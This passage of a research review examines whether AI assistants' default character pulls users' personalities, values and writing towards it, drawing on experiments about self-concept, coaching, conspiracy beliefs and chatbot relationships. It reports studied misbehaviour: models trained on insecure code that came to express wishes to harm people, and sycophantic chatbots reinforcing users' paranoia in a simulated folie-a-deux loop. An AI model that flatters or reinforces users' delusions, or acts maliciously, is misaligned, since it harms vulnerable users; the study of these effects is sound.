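4. These changes last long enough to add up.

The first premise is largely true, and the other three are disputed. In the loop model, the second premise means that the mirroring ratio is well below 1. If the ratio is 0.5 and the pulls are equally strong, any two users would end up a third closer together, wherever the default is on the scale.

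### Where the default character comes from

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains the default character by the two stages of a model's training. The first is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict how texts continue. To continue a story well in which Linda has asked David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the model needs some representation of what David wants and how he might behave. After training on enough text, it can simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and the AI systems of science fiction.

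In the second stage, post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and reinforce the replies they prefer. According to the persona selection model, this selects and refines one character from the existing repertoire. The user is then mostly talking to that character.

Some of the best evidence comes from models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, which then also expressed a desire to harm people. This is easier to explain if the training changed the kind of character the model simulates than if it taught only a coding habit, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. The same training did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Researchers have also found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks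 how much its current character resembles an AI assistant. The default character sits at one end, close to helpful, professional human types, and the axis already exists before post-training.

If this account is right, developers chose the default character for being helpful, so it is not an average person. Stored memories and profiles only add text to the conversation and don't change the trained model. This makes the second premise plausible but doesn't prove it, because added text can also change which character the model simulates. Marks and colleagues report that emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant end of the axis. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) considers the possibility that a long conversation gives the assistant a character different from the default.

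On the other hand, Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which models drifted significantly from an assigned persona within about eight turns, so a character the user requested may not last either. Adaptation could well be shallow for someone who asks about tax returns and much deeper for someone who confides in an assistant every night. That would count against the hypothesis, since the second person is presumably more open to influence but would see less of the assistant's own character.

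Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their model explains what assistants do, but the drift hypothesis requires only a default character that researchers can measure, wherever that character came from.

### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

The most direct test of the third premise is an experiment by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*. They asked 92 Americans to rate how well each of 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%. Twelve traits were desirable, such as cheerful and loyal, and eight were undesirable, such as stingy and whiny. Participants then chatted with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes (nine on average) and rated themselves again. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to personal topics, such as their most treasured memory, and half to impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular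 on the internet.

GPT-4o had no instructions about its personality, so it showed its default character. To measure that character, the researchers had the model fill in the same form 100 times and averaged the answers. They then calculated how far each participant was from it:

distance = |difference on trait 1| + |difference on trait 2| + … + |difference on trait 20|

with every trait on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured the distance between pairs of participants in the same way.

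| Distance | Before the chat | After the chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant to AI, personal topics | 4.188 | 3.832 | −8.5% |
| Participant to AI, impersonal topics | 4.545 | 4.384 | −3.5% (could be chance) |
| Participant to participant, personal topics | 5.319 | 5.065 | −4.8% |

Dividing these figures by 20 gives the distance from the AI on a typical trait. People who discussed personal topics started about 21 points out of 100 away and finished about 19 points away. Longer conversations went with more movement towards the AI (a correlation of .25), but participants chose how long to talk, so the length may not have been the cause. In the personal-topic group, 72% said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves, which is unsurprising because hardly anyone would notice a shift of two points. The measured traits came up in only 13 of the 1,919 turns, so the AI was not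 simply telling people what they were like.

### A pull towards the AI, or a good mood?

The experiment had no group without a chatbot. The closest substitute is the impersonal-topic group, whose members filled in the same form twice and talked to the same model. Their distance from the AI also fell, by a little under half as much as the other group's. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.026), so the topic probably mattered. The difference also makes it unlikely that the whole result comes from second answers being less noisy, which can make two human speakers seem to converge. But it doesn't show that the AI's character was responsible.

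Many of the personal topics were pleasant, such as what participants were grateful for or an accomplishment that made them proud. Writing about these things in a diary might also have improved their opinion of themselves. GPT-4o gave itself a flattering profile, with 87 for trustworthy and 9 for jealous, so anyone who came to think better of themselves would automatically move closer to that profile on most traits.

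The averages that Li and colleagues published for each trait allow a rough check of whether participants' self-ratings changed because of a pull towards the AI or a good mood. Average ratings fell on all eight undesirable traits, by about 4 points, and rose by about 2.6 points on the six desirable traits on which the AI had clearly rated itself higher than participants had. Either explanation would account for these changes. But participants already rated themselves above the AI on four other desirable traits, so a good mood should raise those ratings and a pull should lower them. Ratings for generous and organised rose by about half a point, while affectionate fell by almost one and loyal by two, so these results don't clearly favour either explanation.

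Another check slightly supports the good-mood explanation. If everyone had moved towards the AI without passing it, the average participant's distance from it would have fallen by at least as much as the group averages moved. Summed over the 20 traits, the averages moved about 0.47 towards the AI, but the average participant's distance fell by only 0.25. Some people must therefore have moved past the AI or away from it. For example, someone who rated their own cheerfulness at 90, above the AI's 79, might have raised it to 95. A general rise in self-ratings would have this effect, although random error in the answers could explain part of the gap.

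People whose personalities started further from the AI's also did not clearly move more towards it. In the loop model, they would, because the AI closes a fixed fraction of the gap between itself and each person. But 92 people are too few to show whether this happens.

A better experiment would give everyone the same personal topics but have some people talk to a cheerful version of the chatbot and others to a reserved version. A third group would write about the topics without a chatbot. If people rated themselves as less outgoing after talking to the reserved chatbot, its character would be the most likely cause.

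The evidence that participants became more like one another is weaker than its statistics suggest. The comparison used 1,035 pairs, but these came from only 46 people. Each person appeared in 45 pairs, so one person who changed a lot would have affected 45 results. The statistical test treated all the pairs as independent, which made the finding look much more certain than it was. Differences between people could also shrink just because the scale has limits, since someone who rates their jealousy at 60 can lower it by 10 points and someone who rates it at 5 can't. Li and colleagues made this comparison only for the personal-topic group, so there is no other group to compare the result with.

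Even if the whole effect is real, it can't simply add up across conversations. If every conversation closed 8.5% of the remaining gap and nothing faded, eight conversations would halve it, and people who use ChatGPT every day would by now describe themselves almost identically. Li and colleagues call the change short-term and closer to a state than a lasting trait, though they think it could persist and accumulate.

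The experiment also didn't test an adaptive assistant. GPT-4o had no memory or profile of the participants, and nobody measured whether its character shifted towards theirs as they talked. The result is at most an estimate of how strongly an unpersonalised assistant draws a new user towards its own character.

### Moving together without moving closer

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, ran a preregistered experiment on values instead of traits, with a better control group. They had 200 American adults write advice for people facing three real dilemmas and fill in a questionnaire about their own values each time. For the second dilemma, three groups could discuss the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed list of considerations that the same three models had produced. The researchers told the models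 to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

After the conversations, all three chatbot groups gave more weight to personal interests, relative to obligations to others, than the control group did. The differences ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 SD and came mainly from values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, the differences had shrunk almost to zero.

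Although people's values moved in the same direction, Rahman and colleagues found no detectable convergence between participants, either in their values or in their advice. This is quite possible. If everybody moves 0.4 points to the right, they are exactly as far apart as before. A pull towards a fixed point brings people together, but a push in a common direction does not. So a change in users' average can't show that an assistant makes them more alike, and a study has to measure the distances between them as well. (With about 50 people in each group, a small amount of convergence could still have escaped notice.)

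The effect also faded quickly, which is a bigger problem for the drift hypothesis because the fourth premise requires changes to last. Chatbots set up to persuade can have longer effects. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements changed those judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. A chatbot that is cheerful by default but not set up to persuade seems closer to the neutral one.

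### Writing that sounds alike

The evidence for convergence is much stronger for what people write with an assistant than for the people themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

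The suggestions made Indian and American pieces more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. A program correctly guessed the writer's country 90.6% of the time when writers had no suggestions and 83.5% of the time when they did. For the leave emails, which gave writers no reason to mention national dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

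The Indian writers moved further than the Americans. With suggestions, their pieces became 0.22 SD more similar to unaided American writing, while the Americans' pieces became 0.12 SD more similar to unaided Indian writing. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. An Indian participant who wrote about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while pieces written with suggestions tended towards sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

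Here too, the similarity scores come from thousands of overlapping pairs, so the statistical tests overstate how certain the results are. More importantly, the suggestions supplied about 53% of the text in the Indian pieces and 42% in the American ones, so the pieces could be more alike even if the participants' own styles were not. Agarwal and colleagues did not have participants write without suggestions afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether those styles had changed.

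The convergence can extend to the opinions people express. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let a random 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly or refused to use it, and their essays were much like those of the group without access. The heavy users' essays were similar to one another and were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than those of the group without access. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were no less satisfied with them. However, people chose how much to use the model, so those with no firm opinion about money may have been more likely to leave the essay to it.

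A second part of the study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised using feedback from experts. They gave the first drafts and the feedback to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' own revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' revisions were larger and all went in much the same direction, even when the models were told only to correct the grammar. When asked for a general revision, the models removed 40% to 60% of the pronouns, which made the essays sound less personal. Because all three companies' models changed the essays in such similar ways, a student could not have avoided the effect by switching to another provider.

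Other research finds that the change is mainly in style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, who found that writing became more uniform and less complex while its core content stayed the same. Argumentative essays may be more vulnerable because their content includes a conclusion, which an edit can easily soften or reverse.

Similar texts would indicate similar people only if the habits carried over into what people write without AI. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that having a model rewrite research abstracts weakened the traces of the writers' native languages. The researchers treat this result as an upper limit because real authors use such tools selectively. They suggest that people who read a lot of AI text might gradually adopt its norms, but they did not test this.

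Users could also drift less directly, through how other people treat them. *PersonaMail* (2026) points out that a polite, generic email can lose the casualness, humour and cultural references its writer would naturally have used. If a sarcastic man lets an assistant write all his emails, he will seem blander to his colleagues, and they may treat him accordingly. He could eventually become blander himself, though nobody has tested this either.

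### Converging within types

*AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (Nautilus, 2025), an essay by an AI ethicist, accepts that chatbots adapt to their users' personalities but argues that they lead similar users to similar conclusions, an effect it calls "intellectual leveling". Each user may feel that they discovered the conclusion themselves, although thousands of others have reached it too. This hypothesis falls between drift and amplification.

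If this is right, people could become more alike within each type while the population as a whole became more varied. Suppose half of all users are cautious, with scores centred on +1, and half are reckless, with scores centred on −1. The standard deviation is 0.5 within each type and about 1.12 across all users (the square root of 1² + 0.5²). If an assistant halves the standard deviation within each type to 0.25 but moves the centres out to +1.2 and −1.2, the overall standard deviation rises to about 1.23.

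The essay's evidence is weak because it comes mainly from transcripts, many about chatbot consciousness, sent by worried users who contacted the author. People with uneventful chats had no reason to write. The spiral personas are a better-documented case of separate users reaching the same ideas, but those users had very different backgrounds, which suggests one large basin instead of one for each personality type. The hypothesis is easy to test in principle. Researchers could sort users by personality beforehand and measure the spread within and between groups over time.

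### When convergence counts as moderation

A drift towards the assistant's default character moderates some users and takes others further from the average, as in the earlier example of caution. A woman who is more agreeable than average, at +1 SD, might use an assistant that is more agreeable still, at +2 SD. If a year of conversation closes a fifth of the gap, she ends at +1.2 SD. Whether she is then further from the average depends on how many other people use the same assistant, because their drift changes the average too.

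| Who uses the assistant | New population average | Her score | Her distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very few people | 0 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| Half the population | +0.2 | +1.2 | 1.0 |
| Everyone | +0.4 | +1.2 | 0.8 |

The table assumes that the users are typical of the population. The same change in the woman counts as amplification in the first row, moderation in the third and neither in the second. Even in the third row, she would be more agreeable than the same people as before, because everyone has kept their place in the order. A disagreeable man who started at −1 would end at −0.4, which is closer to the average in every row.

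In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants rated themselves 32 out of 100 for crankiness on average, and GPT-4o rated itself 13. A pull towards GPT-4o would therefore take someone who started at 20 further from the participants' average.

The same difficulty applies to opinions. People who used GPT-4o mini heavily wrote more neutral essays about money, which looks like moderation. But the three models' edits made the essays about self-driving cars more supportive of the technology. A student who began as a mild supporter could have ended up as a stronger one.

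## Assistants that push against a user's tendencies

An assistant can moderate people without anyone intending it. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot did so by raising considerations people had overlooked. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026), a review of research on AI and personal growth, describes another case, in which a chatbot echoed people's feelings but answered bad news in slightly more positive language. The people's own messages gradually became more positive too. In the loop model, this is partial mirroring, with a ratio between 0 and 1.

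When an assistant is designed to moderate personality, someone first decides that a user should become, say, calmer or more sociable, and the system works towards that target. In the loop model, changing people may be easier than making the change last. Once the assistant stops, the other influences in the user's life move him back towards his old level, b. If they close 5% of the gap each week, as in the earlier examples, only about half of the change is left after three months. The change lasts only if b itself moves, as it might for a shy woman who joins a choir during the coaching and still has twenty people expecting her every Thursday after it ends.

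### A coach for a chosen trait

The best evidence on both points is older than ChatGPT. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, tested a phone app called PEACH on 1,523 people. Each participant chose one Big Five trait to increase or decrease. For three months they exchanged messages with a chatbot, which gave them information, small tasks to practise, feedback and encouragement. A randomly chosen control group waited a month before starting.

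People with the coach reported larger changes than those still waiting. Those who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of 0.52 SD, and those who wanted less reported a decrease of 0.58 SD. These changes are very large compared with ordinary trait development. Friends, relatives and partners saw an increase of 0.35 SD in people who wanted more of a trait, but no clear change in people who wanted less (−0.22 SD). The University of Zurich's *Smartphone App to Change Your Personality* suggests that this second group mostly wanted to be less emotionally vulnerable, which is hard to see from outside. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended.

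This trial measured traits directly, which most chatbot studies don't, and it also collected reports from people other than the participants. Its weakness is that the control group waited only a month for the coach, so nobody went without it for the full three months or the follow-up. Regression to the mean therefore can't be ruled out, since people may well ask to become less anxious just after an anxious spell.

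Many people also dropped out. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the trial in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* and found that only 552 of the 1,523 participants had filled in the questionnaire at the end. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* gives the share of people who chose each goal at the start. Combined with the figures from the reanalysis, these shares imply that about 41% of those who wanted to be less anxious finished, compared with 29% of those who wanted to be more extraverted. If finishers changed by 0.52 SD and everybody else stayed the same, the average change among all who started would be about 0.19 SD.

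The changes were also narrower than the trait names suggest. Olaru and colleagues found that people who chose extraversion reported becoming much more sociable but did not change on the trait's other components. Those who chose conscientiousness became moderately more productive and organised, but again did not change on the rest of the trait. Observers' ratings changed only slightly in this smaller sample, and the change could be due to chance. The narrowness makes sense if coaching works through practice, since accepting invitations is easier to practise than being energetic.

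Still, the follow-up is encouraging. Under the loop model's invented figures, about half of the change should have faded by then. Either the pull back to the old level is weaker than the model assumes, or the participants' lives had changed along with their habits. But the University of Zurich acknowledges that the changes might still be temporary fluctuations.

### Coaches since ChatGPT

There appears to be no published trial in which a language model coached people and researchers measured their Big Five traits before and after. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* reports a 2025 trial that measured changes in personality traits, but without a language model as the coach. People with multiple sclerosis and healthy older adults used an app for twelve weeks to set and track goals. Their conscientiousness rose compared with a waiting-list group,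 while their neuroticism didn't change, so they weren't simply describing themselves more favourably overall. But only 44 of the 60 participants finished, and they also had scheduled coaching sessions, so the rise can't be attributed to the app alone.

Vannoy and colleagues describe some shorter experiments with conversational AI. In one, people who completed a four-week social skills programme reported less trait anxiety than people who had no training. In another, students talked with an AI agent about either good social interactions or breathing exercises. Those who talked about social interactions reported more contact with other people the next day, and two days later they responded faster in a conversation with a stranger. This new behaviour could become a habit, but nobody checked whether it did.

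It is also unclear how much the AI contributes. Students who used AI to reflect on an assignment did better in a later exam, but in a replication a structured questionnaire worked about as well. These are also all purpose-built programmes. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, another review, points out that hardly any studies have examined people who ask a general-purpose model for advice, as the cautious man does.

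### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A study of beliefs suggests that language models can move people against a strong leaning. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds, while a control group chatted with it about something else. Belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true.

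The journal *Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers had found inconsistencies in their own data but say the findings hold up under reanalysis. In the corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, the main sample falls from 2,190 people to 2,044 and the effect remains about 20%.

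In *Just the Facts*, the same team (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tried to find out why the conversations work. They ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans, removing one possible cause at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 and started at about 81 on average.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard | 10.9 points |
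| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented to the participant as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participant told that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard | 14.6 |
| A single tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

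Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Results from the unrelated conversation show that regression to the mean explains little of the effect, even though the researchers had selected people with high scores. Rapport or apparent neutrality may still contribute, because the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect.

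Whether people think they are talking to a human or an AI doesn't appear to be essential either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human. A separate group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite being recognisable as AI. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that chatbots were less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people suspected a political agenda.

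In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards the theory leaned against it after the standard conversation. The rest became less sure or did not change their view, so "moderated" describes most of these believers better than "converted". There is less evidence about how long the effect lasts than that it happens. The 2026 experiments measured belief only right after the conversation, and the two-month follow-up covered only the first of the two 2024 experiments.

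Evidence can count against a conspiracy theory but not against introversion, which isn't a claim about the world. Caution is somewhere in between. If the man believes that most people with variable-rate mortgages lose their homes, an assistant can show him that he is wrong, but if he knows the odds and simply hates uncertainty, it has no false belief to correct. Even if the assistant does correct him, he might change his mortgage and remain just as cautious about his health. The 2024 conversations also weakened belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed, which hints at wider change, but those theories have much more in common with one another than caution about a mortgage has with caution about health.

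### Pairing people with a different personality

An assistant could also counter a tendency by having the traits its user lacks, such as an orderly assistant for a disorganised person. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, ran the largest test of whether such combinations help people work. They gave 1,258 Americans a GPT-4o partner for 40 minutes and asked each pair to make advertisements for a think tank's report. The partner's instructions randomly set each of its Big Five traits to high or low. Another 1,168 people rated the 7,266 advertisements. The table shows the pairings that clearly changed at least one of the ratings for text, image and likelihood of a click.

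| People high in | Did worse with an AI high in | Did better with an AI high in |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Extraversion |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness, openness |
| Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
| Agreeableness | Extraversion, openness | – |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | – |

Extraverts did better with an extraverted partner and conscientious people with a conscientious one, so these results don't support pairing people with their opposites. They don't support a rule of similarity either, since open people also did better with a conscientious partner. Ju and Aral conclude that each combination has to be tested, as we would expect if the pairing effect, in the sense used earlier for human-AI dyads, were large.

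The largest effect was a loss of 0.39 SD in overall quality for extraverts with a conscientious AI. This is the difference between people at the top and bottom of the extraversion scale, so for two people half the scale apart it would be about 0.2 SD. The instructions changed the AI's behaviour only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 SD on measures of its language, so a stronger manipulation might produce larger or different effects.

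In the three worst pairings, the AI questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more than an AI set low on the same trait. Ju and Aral suggest that this compliance may have lowered quality. If so, the AI's willingness to object may matter more than its personality. The evidence is weak because the differences were small and a language model did the labelling.

Ju and Aral founded a company, Pairium, that sells AI personalisation, so they have an interest in the result. They registered their plans in advance and ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the platform X, where those with better text got more clicks. But their estimate that a good pairing raises clicks by 2.7% comes from multiplying the effect of pairing on quality by the link between quality and clicks. The experiment measured advertisements, so it can't show whether an orderly partner makes anyone more orderly.

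### Ways to build in disagreement

In the simplest design, the assistant asks a question before it agrees. If a user describes a quarrel, it could first ask what the other person would say happened. This brings in the other person's point of view, which sycophantic replies tend to omit, and leaves the user free to answer however they like.

Questions alone may not satisfy people, though. *Rethinking directiveness in AI coaching chatbots* (Terblanche and Brown, 2026) compared two chatbots whose instructions differed in only 8% of their words. One gave advice and challenged assumptions, while the other mostly asked questions and let users find their own answers. The 158 participants, all millennials, rated the directive one higher for usefulness, working relationship and progress towards their goals. Naveed and Fain's participants, by contrast, gave low ratings to a chatbot that held to its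 view. One possible reason for the difference is that the coaching users had set the goal themselves, so they experienced being pushed as help.

An assistant could also present the opposing case. *Just the Facts* suggests that this can be brief, because a single message had about four fifths of the effect of a whole conversation. For an important decision, the assistant could end its answer with the best argument for the option the user is about to reject. The argument has to contain something the user doesn't already know. Disagreement for its own sake probably has much less effect, and the disagreeing chatbots that Rathje and colleagues tested changed attitudes only some of the time.

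In the loop model, opposing a user's tendencies can moderate him less if it leads him to discount the assistant's advice. Suppose an assistant leans as far to one side of its default character as the user leans to the other, a mirroring ratio of −1. If it influences him as strongly as the rest of his life does, he settles at a third of his original distance from the default. With an assistant that simply kept to its default character, he would settle at half. But if the constant opposition annoys him and he gives the opposing assistant's advice half as much weight, he settles at half with that assistant too. An assistant that objects rarely, and with good reason, may therefore moderate him more than one that always objects.

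A third possibility is to let users decide how far the system adapts. They might want it to remember their job and preferred answer length but ignore their usual opinions when it judges a quarrel. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) goes further by letting its 300 participants choose the persuasive features of their own behaviour-change programme, and letting some of them then revise the programme in plain language. The experiment measured all outcomes at the end of the session, so it doesn't show whether people stick with a programme they designed.

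Such a setting controls how much the assistant adapts to users, which isn't the same as how much it influences them. A user who switches adaptation off gets the default character, which also influences them. For the choice to mean much, the settings page would have to include this information, and preferably a description of the character.

### Who decides that a trait needs tempering?

Participants in the PEACH trial chose which personality trait to change and in which direction, and the app ruled out only one goal, becoming more prone to negative emotions. An assistant that moderates users' personalities without being asked takes that choice away from them. The main objection to such an assistant is that nobody gave its developer the authority to make the choice.

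An assistant designed to bring people towards the average would keep suggesting parties to a librarian who likes her own company, sees two close friends and turns down most invitations. But the fact that other people are more sociable gives her no reason to be more like them. About a quarter of the people who signed up for PEACH wanted to be more extraverted, but they had volunteered to change, and a contented introvert would have had no reason to sign up.

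She might enjoy a fuller social life, and she may not be able to know until she tries. An assistant could justifiably say so once, or answer frankly if she asked, but it shouldn't tilt every reply towards going out, because she can't weigh a reason it hasn't given her. If she stays at home because she wrongly thinks her colleagues dislike her, the assistant can question that belief and leave her to decide about the party.

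A better reply is that no assistant is neutral. One with an outgoing default character may already be making the librarian more sociable, even if its developer declined to choose a direction. This is a good argument against treating accidental influence as innocent, but it doesn't show that deliberate correction is acceptable. The best assistant for the librarian is probably one that matches her own level of sociability, which wouldn't pull her either way.

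Hiding an assistant's aim from its user would be hard to defend even if it worked better than disclosure, and it may not work better. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. This result is about beliefs and may not extend to traits, but it weakens the claim that an assistant has to hide its aim to have any effect.

Suppose a father who has shouted at his children asks an assistant to help him control his temper. An assistant that only reflected his personality back to him would be no use. Because he chose the goal himself, the assistant has good reason to push against his tendencies, for instance by asking him to wait before he replies to an angry message from his son's school. His request doesn't settle how far the help should go. He wants to stop shouting at home, but he may still want to be firm with a landlord who won't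 fix the boiler. Coaching can change one part of a trait and leave the rest alone, so it makes sense to agree on which situations it covers and on a date to review the arrangement. He may also tell the assistant to stop on a bad evening. That instruction would conflict with his wish to be less governed by his temper, which is a familiar problem with second-order desires.

His children would have a stake in his temper even if he had never asked. An assistant may therefore refuse to help him write something cruel to them, because the refusal concerns what it helps him do to other people. But it needs his agreement before it sets out to make him a milder man.

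If the father agrees, his family could also help judge the results. Friends may not notice when someone worries less, as perhaps happened in the PEACH trial, but children notice shouting. If he says he is calmer and his children disagree, the coaching probably isn't working.

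## What long relationships with chatbots show

Personality traits may take years to change, but most experiments with AI assistants end within an hour. Some people have kept up a relationship with a chatbot since before ChatGPT's release, and a few recent trials have run for weeks. Studies of these people and the longer trials come closer to that timescale, but they have mostly measured loneliness, mood, beliefs and behaviour rather than personality traits.

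### Thirty people in love with a chatbot

*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim that chatbots amplify their users. The researchers interviewed 30 people in romantic or other intimate relationships with chatbots, for more than 62 hours in total. Most were young women recruited on rednote, a Chinese social platform. The relationships had lasted from one month to almost five years, and ten participants also had a human partner.

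Participants' experiences differed widely. One woman had turned to a chatbot to cope with a violent ex-partner. She modelled it on him at first, then gradually reshaped it into a kind of guide. She said she had gone from irritable at work to staying calm when people complained. Another woman said she had become selfish and calculating, and got upset whenever a friend disagreed with her. She said her partner, friends and therapist had all noticed a change for the worse. At least eight participants felt less inclined to spend time with friends and family.

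Pang and colleagues explain all of this by one mechanism. The user shapes the chatbot through its settings and through conversation, and its replies then strengthen whatever emotional direction the user was already taking. They propose that three conditions determine whether this helps or harms. The first is the person's state when the relationship begins. They expect someone who wants to recover from something to do better than someone who wants to avoid other people. The second is self-monitoring, the ability to notice how the relationship affects the rest of one's life and step back. The third is contact with other users, who can offer an outside view. One experienced user, for example, made a point of contacting people who seemed to have isolated themselves with their chatbots.

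In the interviews, people recalled their feelings, beliefs and behaviour. Nobody measured their traits or recorded their state when they began, so the researchers had to infer the starting direction afterwards. That makes the amplification claim very hard to refute, because they can explain any improvement by saying the user was already heading towards recovery, and any decline by saying she was avoiding something. Pang and colleagues also count a chatbot's objections as amplification, because the chatbot objects within a relationship that the user has set up. They list neutral outcomes among the effect's results too, so a user who didn't change would also fit the claim.

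They also use the word loosely when they apply it to the woman who became calmer. An irritable person who becomes less irritable has moved towards the average, which is moderation in the strict sense. The chatbot may have strengthened her wish to change, but that is closer to what a good partner does in the Michelangelo phenomenon than to making her more like herself.

### What would count against the amplifier effect

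A fair test would record what people are like before they start using a chatbot. Researchers could recruit several hundred people who are about to start, half saying they want to practise being close to somebody and half that they want to avoid being hurt again. They would let a random half of each group start immediately, ask the rest to wait six months, and then compare how much time people spend with others.

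| What people wanted at the start | If the chatbot amplifies | If it crowds out other people | If it builds everyone's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| To practise closeness | More time than those who waited | Less | More |
| To avoid being hurt | Less time than those who waited | Less | More |

Only the first pattern supports the amplifier effect. The waiting groups matter because the two kinds of people might become more different even without a chatbot. If those who wanted closeness found it just as often without one, the chatbot would not have amplified the difference.

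Pang and colleagues also call the technology agnostic, meaning that the direction of its effect depends on the user, not the system. Researchers can test this by giving similar people different chatbots, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. They assigned the chatbots at random, so the sycophantic chatbot probably caused its users' slightly lower satisfaction with their social contacts.

The three conditions are still reasonable hypotheses, although cause and effect could run the other way for two of them. A user whose life is going well probably finds it easier to step back from a chatbot and to make friends on a forum. The sample may also make the effect look stronger than it is. Everyone in it was still in such a relationship and had posted about it at least ten times, so it leaves out people who soon lost interest. The researchers disclose that they belong to the community. This helped participants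 speak freely, but the researchers acknowledge that it may also have inclined them towards favourable interpretations.

Romance is also an unusual use of AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even if the effect exists among people in love with a chatbot, it may be absent among people who ask one practical questions, such as how mortgages work.

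### A shared delusion with one person in it

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose a more specific loop. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In their version, one of the two is a chatbot, and the loop has four steps:

1. A user mentions a suspicion, for instance that colleagues are excluding him.
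2. The chatbot treats it as reasonable, because training has made it agreeable and because it adapts to what the user has already written.
3. The user takes the reply for independent confirmation from someone knowledgeable, and becomes surer.
4. He writes his next message from this firmer position, and the chatbot adapts to that.

Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to affect many people slightly and a few badly. They worry most about people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and about isolated people, who have fewer chances to check a suspicion with someone else. Two of the team work in British mental health clinics and have seen something similar in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. They acknowledge that such cases can't establish what caused what.

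To show that the mechanism could work, they simulated 300 conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user whose team had not invited him to lunch, with a level of paranoia that varied from run to run. Another copy played the chatbot in one of six styles, ranging from encouraging paranoia to asking questions. Each conversation lasted ten turns, and a third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Influence ran in both directions. A more paranoid message from the user predicted a more paranoid reply from the chatbot (a coefficient of 0.45), and a more paranoid reply predicted a more paranoid next message from the user (0.37).

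The simulation measured expressed beliefs and involved no human participants, which Dohnány and colleagues admit limits what it can show about people. Using GPT-4o-mini as both user and chatbot makes the problem worse. If the model tends to match the tone of whatever it reads, it will do so in both roles, and the two will influence each other regardless of how real people behave. The researchers also wrote the chatbot's six manners as examples of what a long conversation might produce, so they built in part of the drift that the simulation was meant to illustrate.

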